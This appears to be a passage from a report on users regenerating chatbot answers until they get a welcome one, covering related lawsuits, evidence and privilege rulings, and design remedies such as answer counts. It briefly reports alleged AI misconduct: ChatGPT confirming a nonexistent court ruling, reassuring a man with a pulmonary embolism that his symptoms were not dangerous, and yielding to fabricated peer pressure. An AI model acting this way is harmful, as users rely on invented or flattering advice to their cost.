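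She dismissed her lawyers and asked the court to reopen the case, using a motion that ChatGPT allegedly drafted. She then filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices. In February 2025, the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that her "second thoughts" were not a valid reason. She added Nippon Life to another lawsuit, where she filed 44 further motions and requests, according to the complaint. One of her filings cited *Carr v. Gateway*, with a reference to a decision that doesn't exist.

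Nippon Life claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break a contract, helped her misuse the courts to harass the insurer, and practised law without a licence. Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

If the allegations are true, Dela Torre did something close to shopping between advisers, because she rejected an unwelcome answer from her lawyer and acted on a welcome one that ChatGPT gave to a leading question. But the complaint doesn't allege that she regenerated any answers. Its dates make the first claim harder to prove, because she told her lawyer on January 3, 2025 that she wanted to reopen the case, and didn't begin asking ChatGPT for legal help until around January 7. It would be even harder to show that a chatbot induced someone to act if they had regenerated its responses until they got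 the answer they already wanted.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help, and that whether she made appropriate arguments "is a question of her actions".

According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), Nippon Life argues in its reply that a company is responsible for its tool under product-liability law, that OpenAI showed its intent through how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring systems. The insurer also cited a statement in which OpenAI called AI agents that had hacked another company "hyperfocused" on their goal. Nippon Life considers this inconsistent with describing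 ChatGPT as a mere predictor of words.

Kalish criticizes OpenAI for saying that ChatGPT widens access to justice while denying that it can give legal advice. He also questions the statute Nippon Life chose. Illinois has banned corporations from providing legal services since 1917, but the insurer relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed.

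### Is a chatbot a defective product?

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that product liability law fits the Nippon Life dispute better than the rules against practicing law without a license. A product has a design defect if it carries a foreseeable risk of harm that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced. The article argues that OpenAI should have expected people in legal disputes to rely on ChatGPT because it had advertised that the model could pass the bar exam. OpenAI could have built the system to refuse to draw conclusions about a user's own case.

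Under this approach, a court would ask whether the design had adequate controls. It wouldn't have to treat every bad conversation as a separate wrong or decide whether software can practise law. The article also argues that a disclaimer doesn't shield a manufacturer from liability for an unreasonably dangerous design.

This is a proposal, and according to the article, no court had yet applied product liability to generative AI in this way. The alternative design the article recommends would also have a drawback, because a chatbot that refused to draw any conclusion about a user's own case would be little use to a tenant who can't afford a lawyer and whose landlord is clearly in the wrong.

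Product liability could suit answer shopping well, because the defect might lie in how the chatbot handles repeated questions. An injured user could argue that the chatbot replaced a warning with an all-clear without indicating that they conflicted. She might not have to show that the all-clear was negligent on its own. The provider would respond that a user who regenerated the answer six times had read the earlier answers, including the warning.

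### The pastor's lawsuit

The second lawsuit concerns medical advice. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in July 2026. MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis* (2026) reports that he accuses them of negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine.

Winters alleges that he asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells, one of which had forced him to stop mid-sermon. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) reports that the chatbot gradually stopped recommending a doctor and told him that his symptoms were "not something dangerous". He spent weeks in a recliner before going to hospital in July 2025 with a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung usually caused by a blood clot. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT had advised him to remain largely immobile, according to MDLinx's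 *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. The reports date from around the time the lawsuit was filed and mention no ruling.

Winters says the chatbot's warnings faded as the conversation went on, without any attempt by him to get rid of them, whereas an answer shopper removes the warning herself. But like a shopper, he had apparently read advice to see a doctor earlier, so OpenAI could argue that he knew he should. If the case reaches a judgment, the court may have to decide how much an early warning counts against a user once the same chatbot has contradicted it. That would be the most useful ruling so far for judging answer shoppers.

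### When a lawyer's approval doesn't help

People accused of fraud sometimes argue that a lawyer had approved their plan, which is called the advice-of-counsel defence. Under the Second Circuit's *United States v. Novis (Denkberg)* (2025), the defendant must have honestly sought a lawyer's advice, told the lawyer all the facts, and followed the advice in good faith, believing it to be correct. Meeting these conditions is evidence that the defendant didn't intend to defraud anyone. It doesn't excuse the fraud if the prosecution proves that intent beyond reasonable doubt.

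The defendants, Gary Denkberg and Sean Novis, ran a direct-mail business in New York. For about 12 years they sent people notices suggesting that they had won a large cash prize and only needed to pay a fee of $20 to $40. Those who paid received a thin booklet about other companies' sweepstakes. The scheme brought in about $80 million, and many of the victims were elderly or ill. Lawyers reviewed the notices throughout and approved most of them, sometimes with small changes.

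A jury convicted both men anyway, and the judge sentenced them to 66 and 90 months in prison. During deliberations, the jurors had asked whether someone could mislead people on purpose but not intend to break the law, because a lawyer had told him his conduct was legal. The judge replied that a person who intends to defraud cannot rely on a lawyer's advice in good faith.

The appeals court agreed. It reasoned that if relying on legal advice were enough, a fraudster could seek out unreasonable or incomplete advice to prepare an excuse. There was plenty of evidence that these two defendants had done something similar. Their lawyers advised them on advertising law, not criminal law, and warned that regulators might take a different view. One lawyer testified that nobody had told him how the mailing schedule targeted the same vulnerable people. When lawyers warned that the disclaimers were hard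 to read, the defendants' copywriter put them in a small, light font. The court also sent its opinion to the authorities that discipline lawyers.

In Bloomberg Government's *Advice of Counsel Safe Harbor Has Limits* (2025), former prosecutor Joel Cohen describes a client who already suspects that their plan is illegal and just wants a sign-off to point to if the government investigates. Cohen writes that such a client doesn't care whether the lawyer is any good.

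In June 2026, the Second Circuit (2026) took a similarly strict view of disclosure when it upheld the conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had wanted to tell the jury that lawyers had structured loans to him and other executives, but he conceded that he never told the lawyers the money came from FTX's customers. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the appeals court approved because the lawyers' involvement could have given his conduct "a misplaced air of legality".

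### How a shopped answer would fare

A chatbot's answer can't support the advice-of-counsel defence in its usual form, because a chatbot isn't a lawyer. A defendant could still try to use it as evidence of an honest belief. In a hypothetical case, a business owner selling shares in her company has just learned that her largest customer is leaving, and she asks a chatbot whether she has to tell investors. The first four replies are yes, and she regenerates each one. The fifth is that she can keep quiet unless somebody asks. She keeps quiet, and the investors lose their money.

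She may be able to show full disclosure, because her unchanged prompt gave the chatbot the same facts every time. Good faith would be harder to show, because she stopped asking when she liked the conclusion, and she would have to persuade a jury that she believed one answer when four from the same system had contradicted it. The jury in the prize-notice case could also consider whether the defendants thought their lawyers competent and whether the advice was reasonable. She would find it hard to argue that she thought the chatbot competent, or that its advice was reasonable, when it had given opposite answers to the same facts.

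She might still have an honest explanation. Perhaps the first four answers described rules for companies listed on a stock exchange, but hers is a small private firm. Someone who asks a second lawyer because the first misunderstood the facts isn't acting in bad faith, and the same should apply to a chatbot user. An owner who asked only once and read that she could keep quiet would be in a stronger position, though a jury might think it careless to trust a chatbot with such an important decision.

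In many everyday disputes, this wouldn't matter because liability doesn't depend on what the person believed. A tenant can owe three months' rent even if he sincerely thought his lease let him leave. Belief matters most for fraud and other wrongs that require intent or knowledge, and it sometimes affects the size of the penalty.

### Whether chats with a chatbot are private

To examine what an answer shopper believed, a court needs to see what she read. Bradley Heppner, a businessman accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home, and Heppner tried to keep the exchanges from prosecutors.

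In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with a chatbot. He believed it was the first American decision on the question.

Heppner had argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents. This privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found three problems:

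- Claude isn't a lawyer.
- The chats weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and replies and to disclose them to others, including regulators.
- Heppner hadn't used Claude on his lawyers' instructions, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

Rakoff called the last of these a closer question, and suggested that privilege might cover chats that a lawyer had told the client to have. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. Rakoff held that the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, didn't apply either, because its purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking and Heppner had acted on his own.

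A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* the day Rakoff announced his decision. According to Stanford Law School, the judge protected material that a self-represented woman had prepared for her case with ChatGPT. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not amount to showing the material to her opponent. Stanford Law School reconciles the two decisions by noting that she was acting as her own lawyer. That explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because Rakoff also rejected an earlier ruling that people can claim this protection for material no lawyer had requested. Other judges may therefore have to choose between competing views of the doctrine.

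Neither decision offers much protection to most people who regenerate answers until they get one they prefer. A woman asking about a mole, for example, isn't preparing for a trial. She also couldn't claim anything like doctor-patient privilege under Rakoff's reasoning. He wrote that all recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which rules out a chatbot.

### Discarded answers as evidence

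The answers a shopper discards could therefore become evidence of what she knew. In the earlier example, a driver regenerated six warnings about a sedating medicine and then injured a cyclist. To prove negligence, the cyclist needs to show only that a careful person wouldn't have driven. Recklessness usually requires proof that the driver knew of the risk and ignored it, and it can lead to punitive damages or a criminal charge. The six warnings would be strong evidence that he knew. In the prize-notice case, the complaints the defendants had received and ignored similarly helped to prove their intent.

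The record could also hurt the provider, as evidence that its chatbot sometimes tells people they can drive on the medicine. It could help a user who asked once, received no warning and reasonably believed the reply. But the record may be incomplete, because a provider may not keep every version for long. Investigators found Heppner's documents at his home and didn't need to get them from Anthropic. A user who deletes chats while expecting a lawsuit risks being punished by a court for destroying evidence.

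Lawyers could shop for chatbot answers too. In Heppner's case, prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and Rakoff cited its reply that it could not. Nippon Life's complaint includes a screenshot in which ChatGPT confirms and summarises the nonexistent ruling in *Carr v. Gateway*. Nothing suggests that the prosecutors or Nippon Life asked repeatedly and picked the most useful reply, but a single screenshot wouldn't show whether they had. A court that wants to know what a chatbot usually tells people should ask how many times the party tried and see all the answers.

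### Dividing the damages

A court may have to divide damages according to fault. Most American states reduce an injured person's compensation by her own share of the blame, a rule called comparative fault. In some states she gets nothing if that share is too large.

Suppose a woman regenerates a chatbot's answers until one calls a breast lump harmless, and the delay in treatment costs her $400,000. A jury finds her 60% at fault and the provider 40%. In California, where Winters sued, she could recover 40% of her loss, or $160,000. In Illinois, where Nippon Life sued, she would get nothing, because the state bars negligence claims by people who are more than half at fault. If the jury put only 20% of the fault on her, she would get $320,000 in either state. Many juries might put most of the blame on someone who deliberately kept regenerating answers until she got the one she wanted, so whether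 she was compensated could depend on where she sued.

The cyclist did nothing wrong, so his compensation wouldn't shrink. He could try to sue both the driver and the provider. States differ on whether he could collect the full amount from either one or only that party's share, which would matter if the driver had no money.

Before dividing damages between the woman and the provider, a court would have to decide whether the provider caused the harm. The provider could argue that she would have kept asking, or opened another chatbot, until she got good news. She could reply that without the false reassurance she would have had only warnings, and might have given in and called a doctor. No court appears to have ruled on causation or divided damages in a case between an answer shopper and a provider.

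A provider could cite its terms of use to increase the user's share of the blame. OpenAI told the court in Chicago that its users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* quotes an October 29, 2025 change to OpenAI's terms that prohibits using ChatGPT for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" without appropriate professional involvement. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* explains that the insurer, Nippon Life, treats this change as evidence that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for legal services and acted too late.

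It is unclear how much weight a court would give these terms. A ban on tailored medical advice is hard to reconcile with a health version of ChatGPT, and a jury might reasonably give more weight to what OpenAI invited people to do with the product. The terms also seem a weak defense against the cyclist or Nippon Life, if neither agreed to them in connection with somebody else's chats. But Rakoff relied on both Anthropic's privacy policy and Claude's disclaimer when he ruled against Heppner, so an answer shopper who claims that she reasonably trusted a chatbot should expect her opponent to quote similar passages.

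## How could a system show users the spread of its answers or prevent shopping?

A chatbot could generate several answers to a question and show the user how many reach each conclusion. It could also make an unwelcome answer harder to replace, for example by repeating it or by asking what has changed. Showing the counts seems more useful because it also helps people who ask only once, but nobody appears to have tested it on users hoping for a particular answer. Neither approach stops users from trying another company's chatbot.

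### Sorting answers by what they conclude

Suppose the woman with the mole has read four answers that advise her to see a doctor today. She regenerates once more, and the fifth answer calls the mole harmless. Under it, the chatbot could display a notice:

> Four of five answers advised seeing a doctor today. Trying again gives you another answer from the same model, not a corrected one.

The system already has the five texts and only needs to sort them by the advice they give. This is tricky because two answers with the same advice rarely use the same words.

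One way to do it comes from semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it a year later to detect made-up facts. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sets out the steps. The system draws *k* answers at a temperature above zero. A smaller language model compares them in pairs and estimates how likely it is that one follows from the other. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other with a probability above 0.5. If *p_c* is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy is

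H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Dividing H by log *k* gives a score between 0 and 1. With five answers, some possible scores are:

| How five answers divide | Score |
|---|---|
| All five agree | 0 |
| Four against one | 0.31 |
| Three against two | 0.42 |
| Five different conclusions | 1 |

This version needs only the share of answers in each group. The original also uses the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which outsiders can't always see, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) explains. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) avoids comparing answers in pairs by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping answers whose numbers are close together.

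In a notice to users, the groups matter more than the score, because four warnings and one all-clear get the same score, 0.31, as one warning and four all-clears.

The grouping can also separate answers that give the same main advice. "See a doctor today" follows from "see a doctor today and photograph the mole first", but not the other way round, so a strict test would put them in different groups. Long medical answers nearly always differ in details like this. A system would probably do better to pick out each answer's main recommendation and compare only those.

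### What the count costs and how far to trust it

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* reports that measuring semantic entropy, or how much a model's answers differ in meaning, takes five to ten times as much computing power as generating a single answer. It also describes a method that needs less, in which a small added program estimates the entropy from the model's internal calculations while it processes one answer. That estimate could warn users that answers vary, but it wouldn't show how many advise seeing a doctor.

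The notice to the woman with the mole requires little extra computation, because the chatbot had already generated the five answers at her request. But a user who asks once and gets the rare all-clear would see no notice. To help that user, the system would have to generate other answers in the background. It could do this only for questions where a mistake could do serious harm, and reuse the count when many people ask the same question.

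Five answers give only a rough idea of what a chatbot usually recommends. If four out of five answers about a mole contain a warning, the chatbot's overall warning rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%, by a standard statistical method. Eighty warnings out of 100 would narrow the range to between 71% and 87%. A small sample can also miss a rare answer. If one answer in ten calls the mole harmless, a set of five will contain no such answer 59% of the time, and the system would need 29 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one.

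Counting only the answers a shopper has seen also tends to overstate how often the chatbot gives the answer she wants, because she stops as soon as she gets it. If a chatbot calls a mole harmless 10% of the time, and users keep asking until it does, harmless answers will make up an average of 26% of each user's total. Someone who weighs each answer as evidence, as in the earlier drug example, can allow for this, but someone who reads the total as the chatbot's usual rate will be misled. To report that rate, a system should draw a fixed number of answers itself.

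Even an accurate count shows only how consistent the chatbot is. A model that always repeats the same mistake has an entropy of zero. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests also checking the probability the model assigned to its own words, since this can be low even for an answer it gives every time.

### What happens when people see several answers

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the US and the UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, and then answered three questions about the content. The passages came from ChatGPT, with some editing. Some correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany.

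People who read conflicting passages rated the assistant as less capable. On average, they scored about the same on the three questions as other people, but after adjusting for factors such as how many passages were correct, the researchers found that conflict raised scores by 0.13 standard deviations, a small effect. The benefit appeared with two passages but not three, possibly because three were too many to read carefully.

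Conflict between passages also made people more likely to keep their own opinion. Among those whose first answer differed from the assistant's, 54 of 57 switched when all the passages they read agreed. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. Keeping their opinion helps people only if they were right to begin with. Of the 16 people who started with the correct answer and then read two wrong passages and one right one, 11 gave up the correct answer.

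Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed more answers to fewer people. Each of 19 people at a university considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or how an engineer can keep a healthy work-life balance. In varying order, they saw one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. Their questionnaire ratings of workload, trust and how human the system seemed did not differ significantly between the three displays. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

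In interviews, participants described checking the answers against one another. One who saw conflicting solutions to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, whose ten answers agreed, said they would not even have checked Google. Distrusting conflicting answers could protect a user from a bad one, but trusting answers because they agree could make a user more likely to accept a bad one, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

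### Agreement may persuade more than disagreement warns

A newer experiment found only the harmful effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether 16 used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Half also saw the model's two separate assessments, one of the photographs and one of details such as mileage. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

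When the assessments agreed, showing them led people to follow more of the correct advice (80%, up from 71%) but reject less of the wrong advice (25%, down from 38%). People treated agreement as proof that the advice was correct, although in this experiment it was no evidence of that. When the assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

The car assessments are a fairly close parallel to regenerated answers, because both assessments came from one model and could share its errors. But the participants weren't told what a disagreement meant. They were also right not to treat it as a warning, since the advice was no less accurate when the assessments conflicted. Agreement among a chatbot's answers is at least weakly associated with their being right, so a notice explaining this might have more effect.

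Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict. A chatbot that generated five answers would display a notice if they split four to one, but nothing if all five agreed. At first, this would avoid falsely reassuring users, though regular users might learn that no notice means agreement.

Other research suggests that people react to contradictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Links to sources helped too. But the result for contradictions rests on only three explanations. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also found that people relied less on inconsistent responses, and even less if they had first watched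 a video that presented language models as machines. A notice might therefore work better if it also explains why the answers differ.

### A count or a confidence score

A chatbot could turn the split among its answers into a confidence score, but users may not know what the score means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users about such scores. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

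The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. People who saw an indicator of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, while those who saw an indicator of low confidence rated it at 3.62. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust in the chatbot.

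A difference of 0.15 points is unlikely to change many decisions about a mole. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found a similarly small effect. When participants saw an uncertainty score for a model's whole answer, their confidence in their own final answer fell from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5.

If a user asks about a mole, a notice that reads "Four of five answers advised seeing a doctor today" should be harder to misread than "80% confident", because the user could count the answers. The user might still take it to mean an 80% chance that the mole is dangerous. The notice could add that the count measures how consistent the chatbot is, not how likely the illness is, but each extra sentence makes people less likely to read it.

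Some users will want to see the answers themselves. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain list of outputs with a graph that merges shared words and branches where the outputs differ. In three experiments, with 47, 44 and 40 people, participants were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph than with the list when judging which of two sets was more varied. With the list, they were 6 points more accurate on details of a single set and 10 points more accurate on differences between two sets. The texts were short descriptions of fantasy monsters and places, and the graph became unreadable when texts varied a lot, as medical answers do. A count with the full answers one click away would probably suit patients better than a graph.

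### Would a displayed minority answer make shopping quicker?

Showing several answers at once could make shopping easier. If one answer in ten calls a woman's mole harmless, she needs ten tries on average to get that answer, but a page of ten answers would probably include it. One of the people Swoopes and colleagues interviewed liked having several responses because "I can always find some information that I really approve of." That does little harm when the question is about work-life balance, but the woman could pick the answer she wants about her mole in the same way.

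She might also find the disagreement encouraging. One of Lee and colleagues' participants noticed that one of two conflicting passages matched their own earlier answer and took this as a sign that it could be correct. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with AI, lists four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias: a firm prior belief, ambiguous evidence, a source that seems credible, and a wish to reach a particular conclusion. All four could be present when a trusted chatbot gives her conflicting answers. Most people in Lee and colleagues' experiment followed the majority, but they had no personal stake in who won the most Nobel prizes.

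On the other hand, a shopper who sees the count can no longer mistake the welcome answer for a correction. The display also helps people who aren't shopping. If 1,000 women each ask once about similar moles, about 100 will read that the mole is harmless without knowing that the chatbot usually answers otherwise. A notice would reach all 100. Unless shoppers are very common, the benefit to these women probably outweighs the harm of letting a shopper find the welcome answer without regenerating nine times.

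The design could reduce that harm. The system could describe the minority answer without printing it in full, and explain what it depends on, for example "One answer called the mole harmless, assuming that it hasn't changed." The user could then check whether the mole has changed. The majority answer should come first, since Lee and colleagues found that people did worse on the main question when the first passage they read was wrong. The notice could also be part of the text that users copy or photograph, so that a friend who receives the "harmless" answer sees the four warnings too, although a determined user would crop the notice out.

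A tenant with an ambiguous lease should see the minority answer in full, since he needs the arguments on both sides.

Showing the full list of answers may leave someone with health anxiety worse off, because they could see a rare, alarming one straight away. A provider could make the list optional and keep it off for users who ask the same question day after day, though it would have to guess why they were asking.

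### What chatbots show now

Leading chatbots mostly leave users to count how many answers agree. Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, could return three responses at once, as Swoopes and colleagues mention. Gemini and ChatGPT both still let users regenerate an answer. Gemini keeps the earlier versions and ChatGPT apparently doesn't always, but neither appears to show users how many earlier answers disagreed with the latest one.

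OpenAI's and Anthropic's public rules for their models address uncertainty only within a single reply. OpenAI's Model Spec says models should express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does, and take more care when one wrong piece of advice could cause serious harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. But a model can't see the replies that a regenerated answer replaces, so it could follow either rule as well as possible and still sound sure of a conclusion it reaches one time in ten. The software around the model would have to count the answers to report how they split.

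### Making the answer repeat

Another approach is to remove the variation that shoppers rely on. A language model chooses its words using seemingly random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed and the same calculations produce the same text. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), models judged a sample of online discussions five times with fixed seeds and apparently gave identical outputs. A provider could compute the seed from the text of the question, so that everyone who typed the same words got the same answer. To keep the calculations the same, the provider would also need software like that of Thinking Machines, which removes rounding differences but runs more slowly.

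If the seed depends on the prompt's exact text, a shopper could get a new draw by adding a comma. A fixed seed also wouldn't guarantee the same answer from a chatbot that uses outside information. Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers, can behave differently from run to run even at a temperature of zero, because the world around them changes. For example, a chatbot that searches the web may find a different page about moles on the second try.

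Fixing the seed can also lock in a wrong answer. If one in ten generated answers calls a mole harmless, the seed for a given wording has a 10% chance of producing that answer, and if it does, everyone who uses that wording will get it. It would be safer to generate several answers in advance and always return one from the largest group of matching answers, but this again requires extra computation.

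A provider could also store an answer and return it whenever the question comes up again. This takes little computing power, and doctors could review the stored answers to common questions. If the system matches questions with similar meanings, not just identical text, adding a comma won't get the shopper a new answer. But similar questions can need different answers. "Can I take ibuprofen at 12 weeks pregnant?" differs by one digit from the same question at 32 weeks, when the drug is much riskier for the baby. A shopper could also reword the question until the system no longer matches it to the stored one.

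Users may also think less of a stored answer. On compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, the site responded to repeated prompts by randomly either generating a fresh answer, which appeared bit by bit, or replaying a stored one almost instantly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, compared votes on 265 texts that appeared both ways. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it was fresh and 29% when it was a replay. Visitors more often called the replayed text superficial or incorrect.

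A warning that reappears in a fraction of a second could therefore give a reluctant user another reason to reject it. The provider could display it at the usual pace, but that would suggest that the chatbot had considered the question again. A label would be more honest, for example "This is the same answer as before, because your question hasn't changed."

### Training a model to be consistent

A developer could instead train the model to give the same answer to questions that mean the same thing. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) describes one such method, which groups prompts with the same meaning and has the model answer each one in a fresh conversation. The training then rewards answers that are informative and contain similar amounts of information across the group. In one pair,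 both prompts ask which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, but one includes "I am a boy" and the other "I am a girl".

The researchers report that their method reduced variation in recommendations about jobs and investments. They tested it on a very small version of Llama, with one billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to leading chatbots or to medical advice. They designed the method for recommendations with no single right answer, and it doesn't reward correct answers, so using it alone on medical questions could make a model more consistent without making it more accurate.

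Unlike repeatable inference, this kind of training would make rewording less useful to a shopper. She could still add or leave out facts, or pressure the model. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 factual questions that it had answered correctly in each of 30 runs. When researchers put invented answers from other AI agents before each question, all giving the same wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. A shopper could try something similar by writing that three other chatbots had called her mole harmless. A developer would therefore have to train the model to resist pressure as well as to answer consistently.

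### Remembering the question and asking what changed

A chatbot with memory across conversations could recognise a repeated question and tell the user that it advised seeing a doctor yesterday and that nothing in the new message changes that advice. ChatGPT can already draw on a user's earlier chats, but users can turn this off or start a temporary chat without it. They can also delete a conversation, as the friend described on Hacker News did, or open a second account.

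Memory may not make the answer much steadier, either. In the drift experiments described earlier, showing GPT-4o mini its previous answers made its outputs only slightly more alike. If the memory includes the user's complaints about those answers, it might push the model towards agreeing with the user. It is probably safest for the system to carry over the question and the earlier recommendation, without the argument that followed.

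A provider could easily remove the regenerate button from answers about urgent symptoms or legal deadlines, but users could retype the question. Removing the button would also annoy people with harmless reasons for using it, such as the woman who wanted shorter advice about her knee. The provider could instead offer her options such as "Shorter" and "Simpler words", which would rewrite the existing answer and keep its conclusion. The system would need to check that the shorter version hadn't lost a warning.

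Asking what has changed seems better than removing the button. When a user repeats a question, the chatbot could reply:

> You asked about this mole earlier, and the answer was to see a doctor today. Has anything changed since then, or was part of the answer unclear?

If a system requires a new fact or question before it answers again, people with good reasons to ask again can still do so. A tenant whose heating has been out for a month can add that fact, and someone who didn't understand a medical term can ask about it. Someone shopping for a preferred answer would have to make something up. Inventing a symptom takes more effort than pressing a button, and it is much harder to do without noticing.

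The reply should repeat any urgent advice before it asks anything. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets may send the same message three times in a panic, and shouldn't have to explain why before getting a poison centre's number. The chatbot also shouldn't sound suspicious when it asks, since some of these users will be patients whom doctors have already dismissed.

### Fixed answers, shared values and privacy

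The main objection to a fixed answer is that it may be wrong. In the earlier drug example, a system that always gave the chatbot's most common answer would mislead 20% of people instead of 26%. But on the questions it got wrong, it would mislead everyone who asked, and asking again would never reveal the mistake. At present, someone who asks one of those questions twice has an 18% chance of getting two different answers, and might then call a pharmacist.

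A mistake in a stored answer is easier for the provider to find and correct, because every user gets the same text and one correction reaches them all. This is a good reason to store answers only where someone qualified has reviewed them. The system should probably let unreviewed answers vary and tell users when they do.

Giving every user the same answer also spreads one set of values when a decision depends on what the patient cares about. The VALUEPRISM study showed that models already tend to repeat one recommendation on medical dilemmas that divide doctors. Removing the remaining variation would make this worse. But random variation is a poor way to respect different values, since a patient gets the rarer recommendation by luck, not because it suits her. A better system would give everyone the same facts and set out the choice. Two patients considering the same operation would read the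 same survival figures, and each would also read what she would gain or lose by refusing it.

Prabhune and colleagues argue that answers should stay the same when the relevant facts are the same, but may properly differ with a patient's age, other illnesses or pregnancy. A system that recognised repeated questions only by their topic could miss these differences.

Memory raises a stronger privacy objection than a notice does. A record that someone asked nine times in one night about a lump in her breast reveals her fear as well as her question, and prosecutors or an opponent in a lawsuit might obtain it. A provider could limit the risk by counting answers only within the open conversation, which is enough for the notice about the mole. Recognising a question in a new chat requires a record that outlasts the conversation, but the provider could keep it on the user's device or delete it after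 a few days. It could also store a scrambled code instead of the text, though an ordinary code of this kind would not match a reworded question.

### When the user tries another chatbot

All of these measures stop working when the user opens another company's chatbot. In principle, companies could share records of repeated questions, as doctors share prescription records. But prescription databases cover a limited list of dangerous drugs, while this one would have to hold people's questions about their health and legal troubles. That seems far too intrusive just to stop people from getting a second answer.

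A provider could anticipate users turning to other companies' models by showing what those models answer. This would be fairer to users than leaving those answers out, and it would reveal some disagreements that one model's answers can't. But it could also make a shared mistake look more certain. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models and human experts identified what had gone wrong for students in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the experts' agreed answers. A notice that "three chatbots agree" could likewise mislead a patient if all three are wrong.

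The other measures can still help even though users can easily switch chatbots. Someone who presses "Try again" out of worry or habit may stop when she reads that in four of five answers the chatbot advised her to see a doctor today. Someone who reads that and opens another chatbot has at least seen the count, and can no longer mistake a different answer from the first chatbot for a correction.
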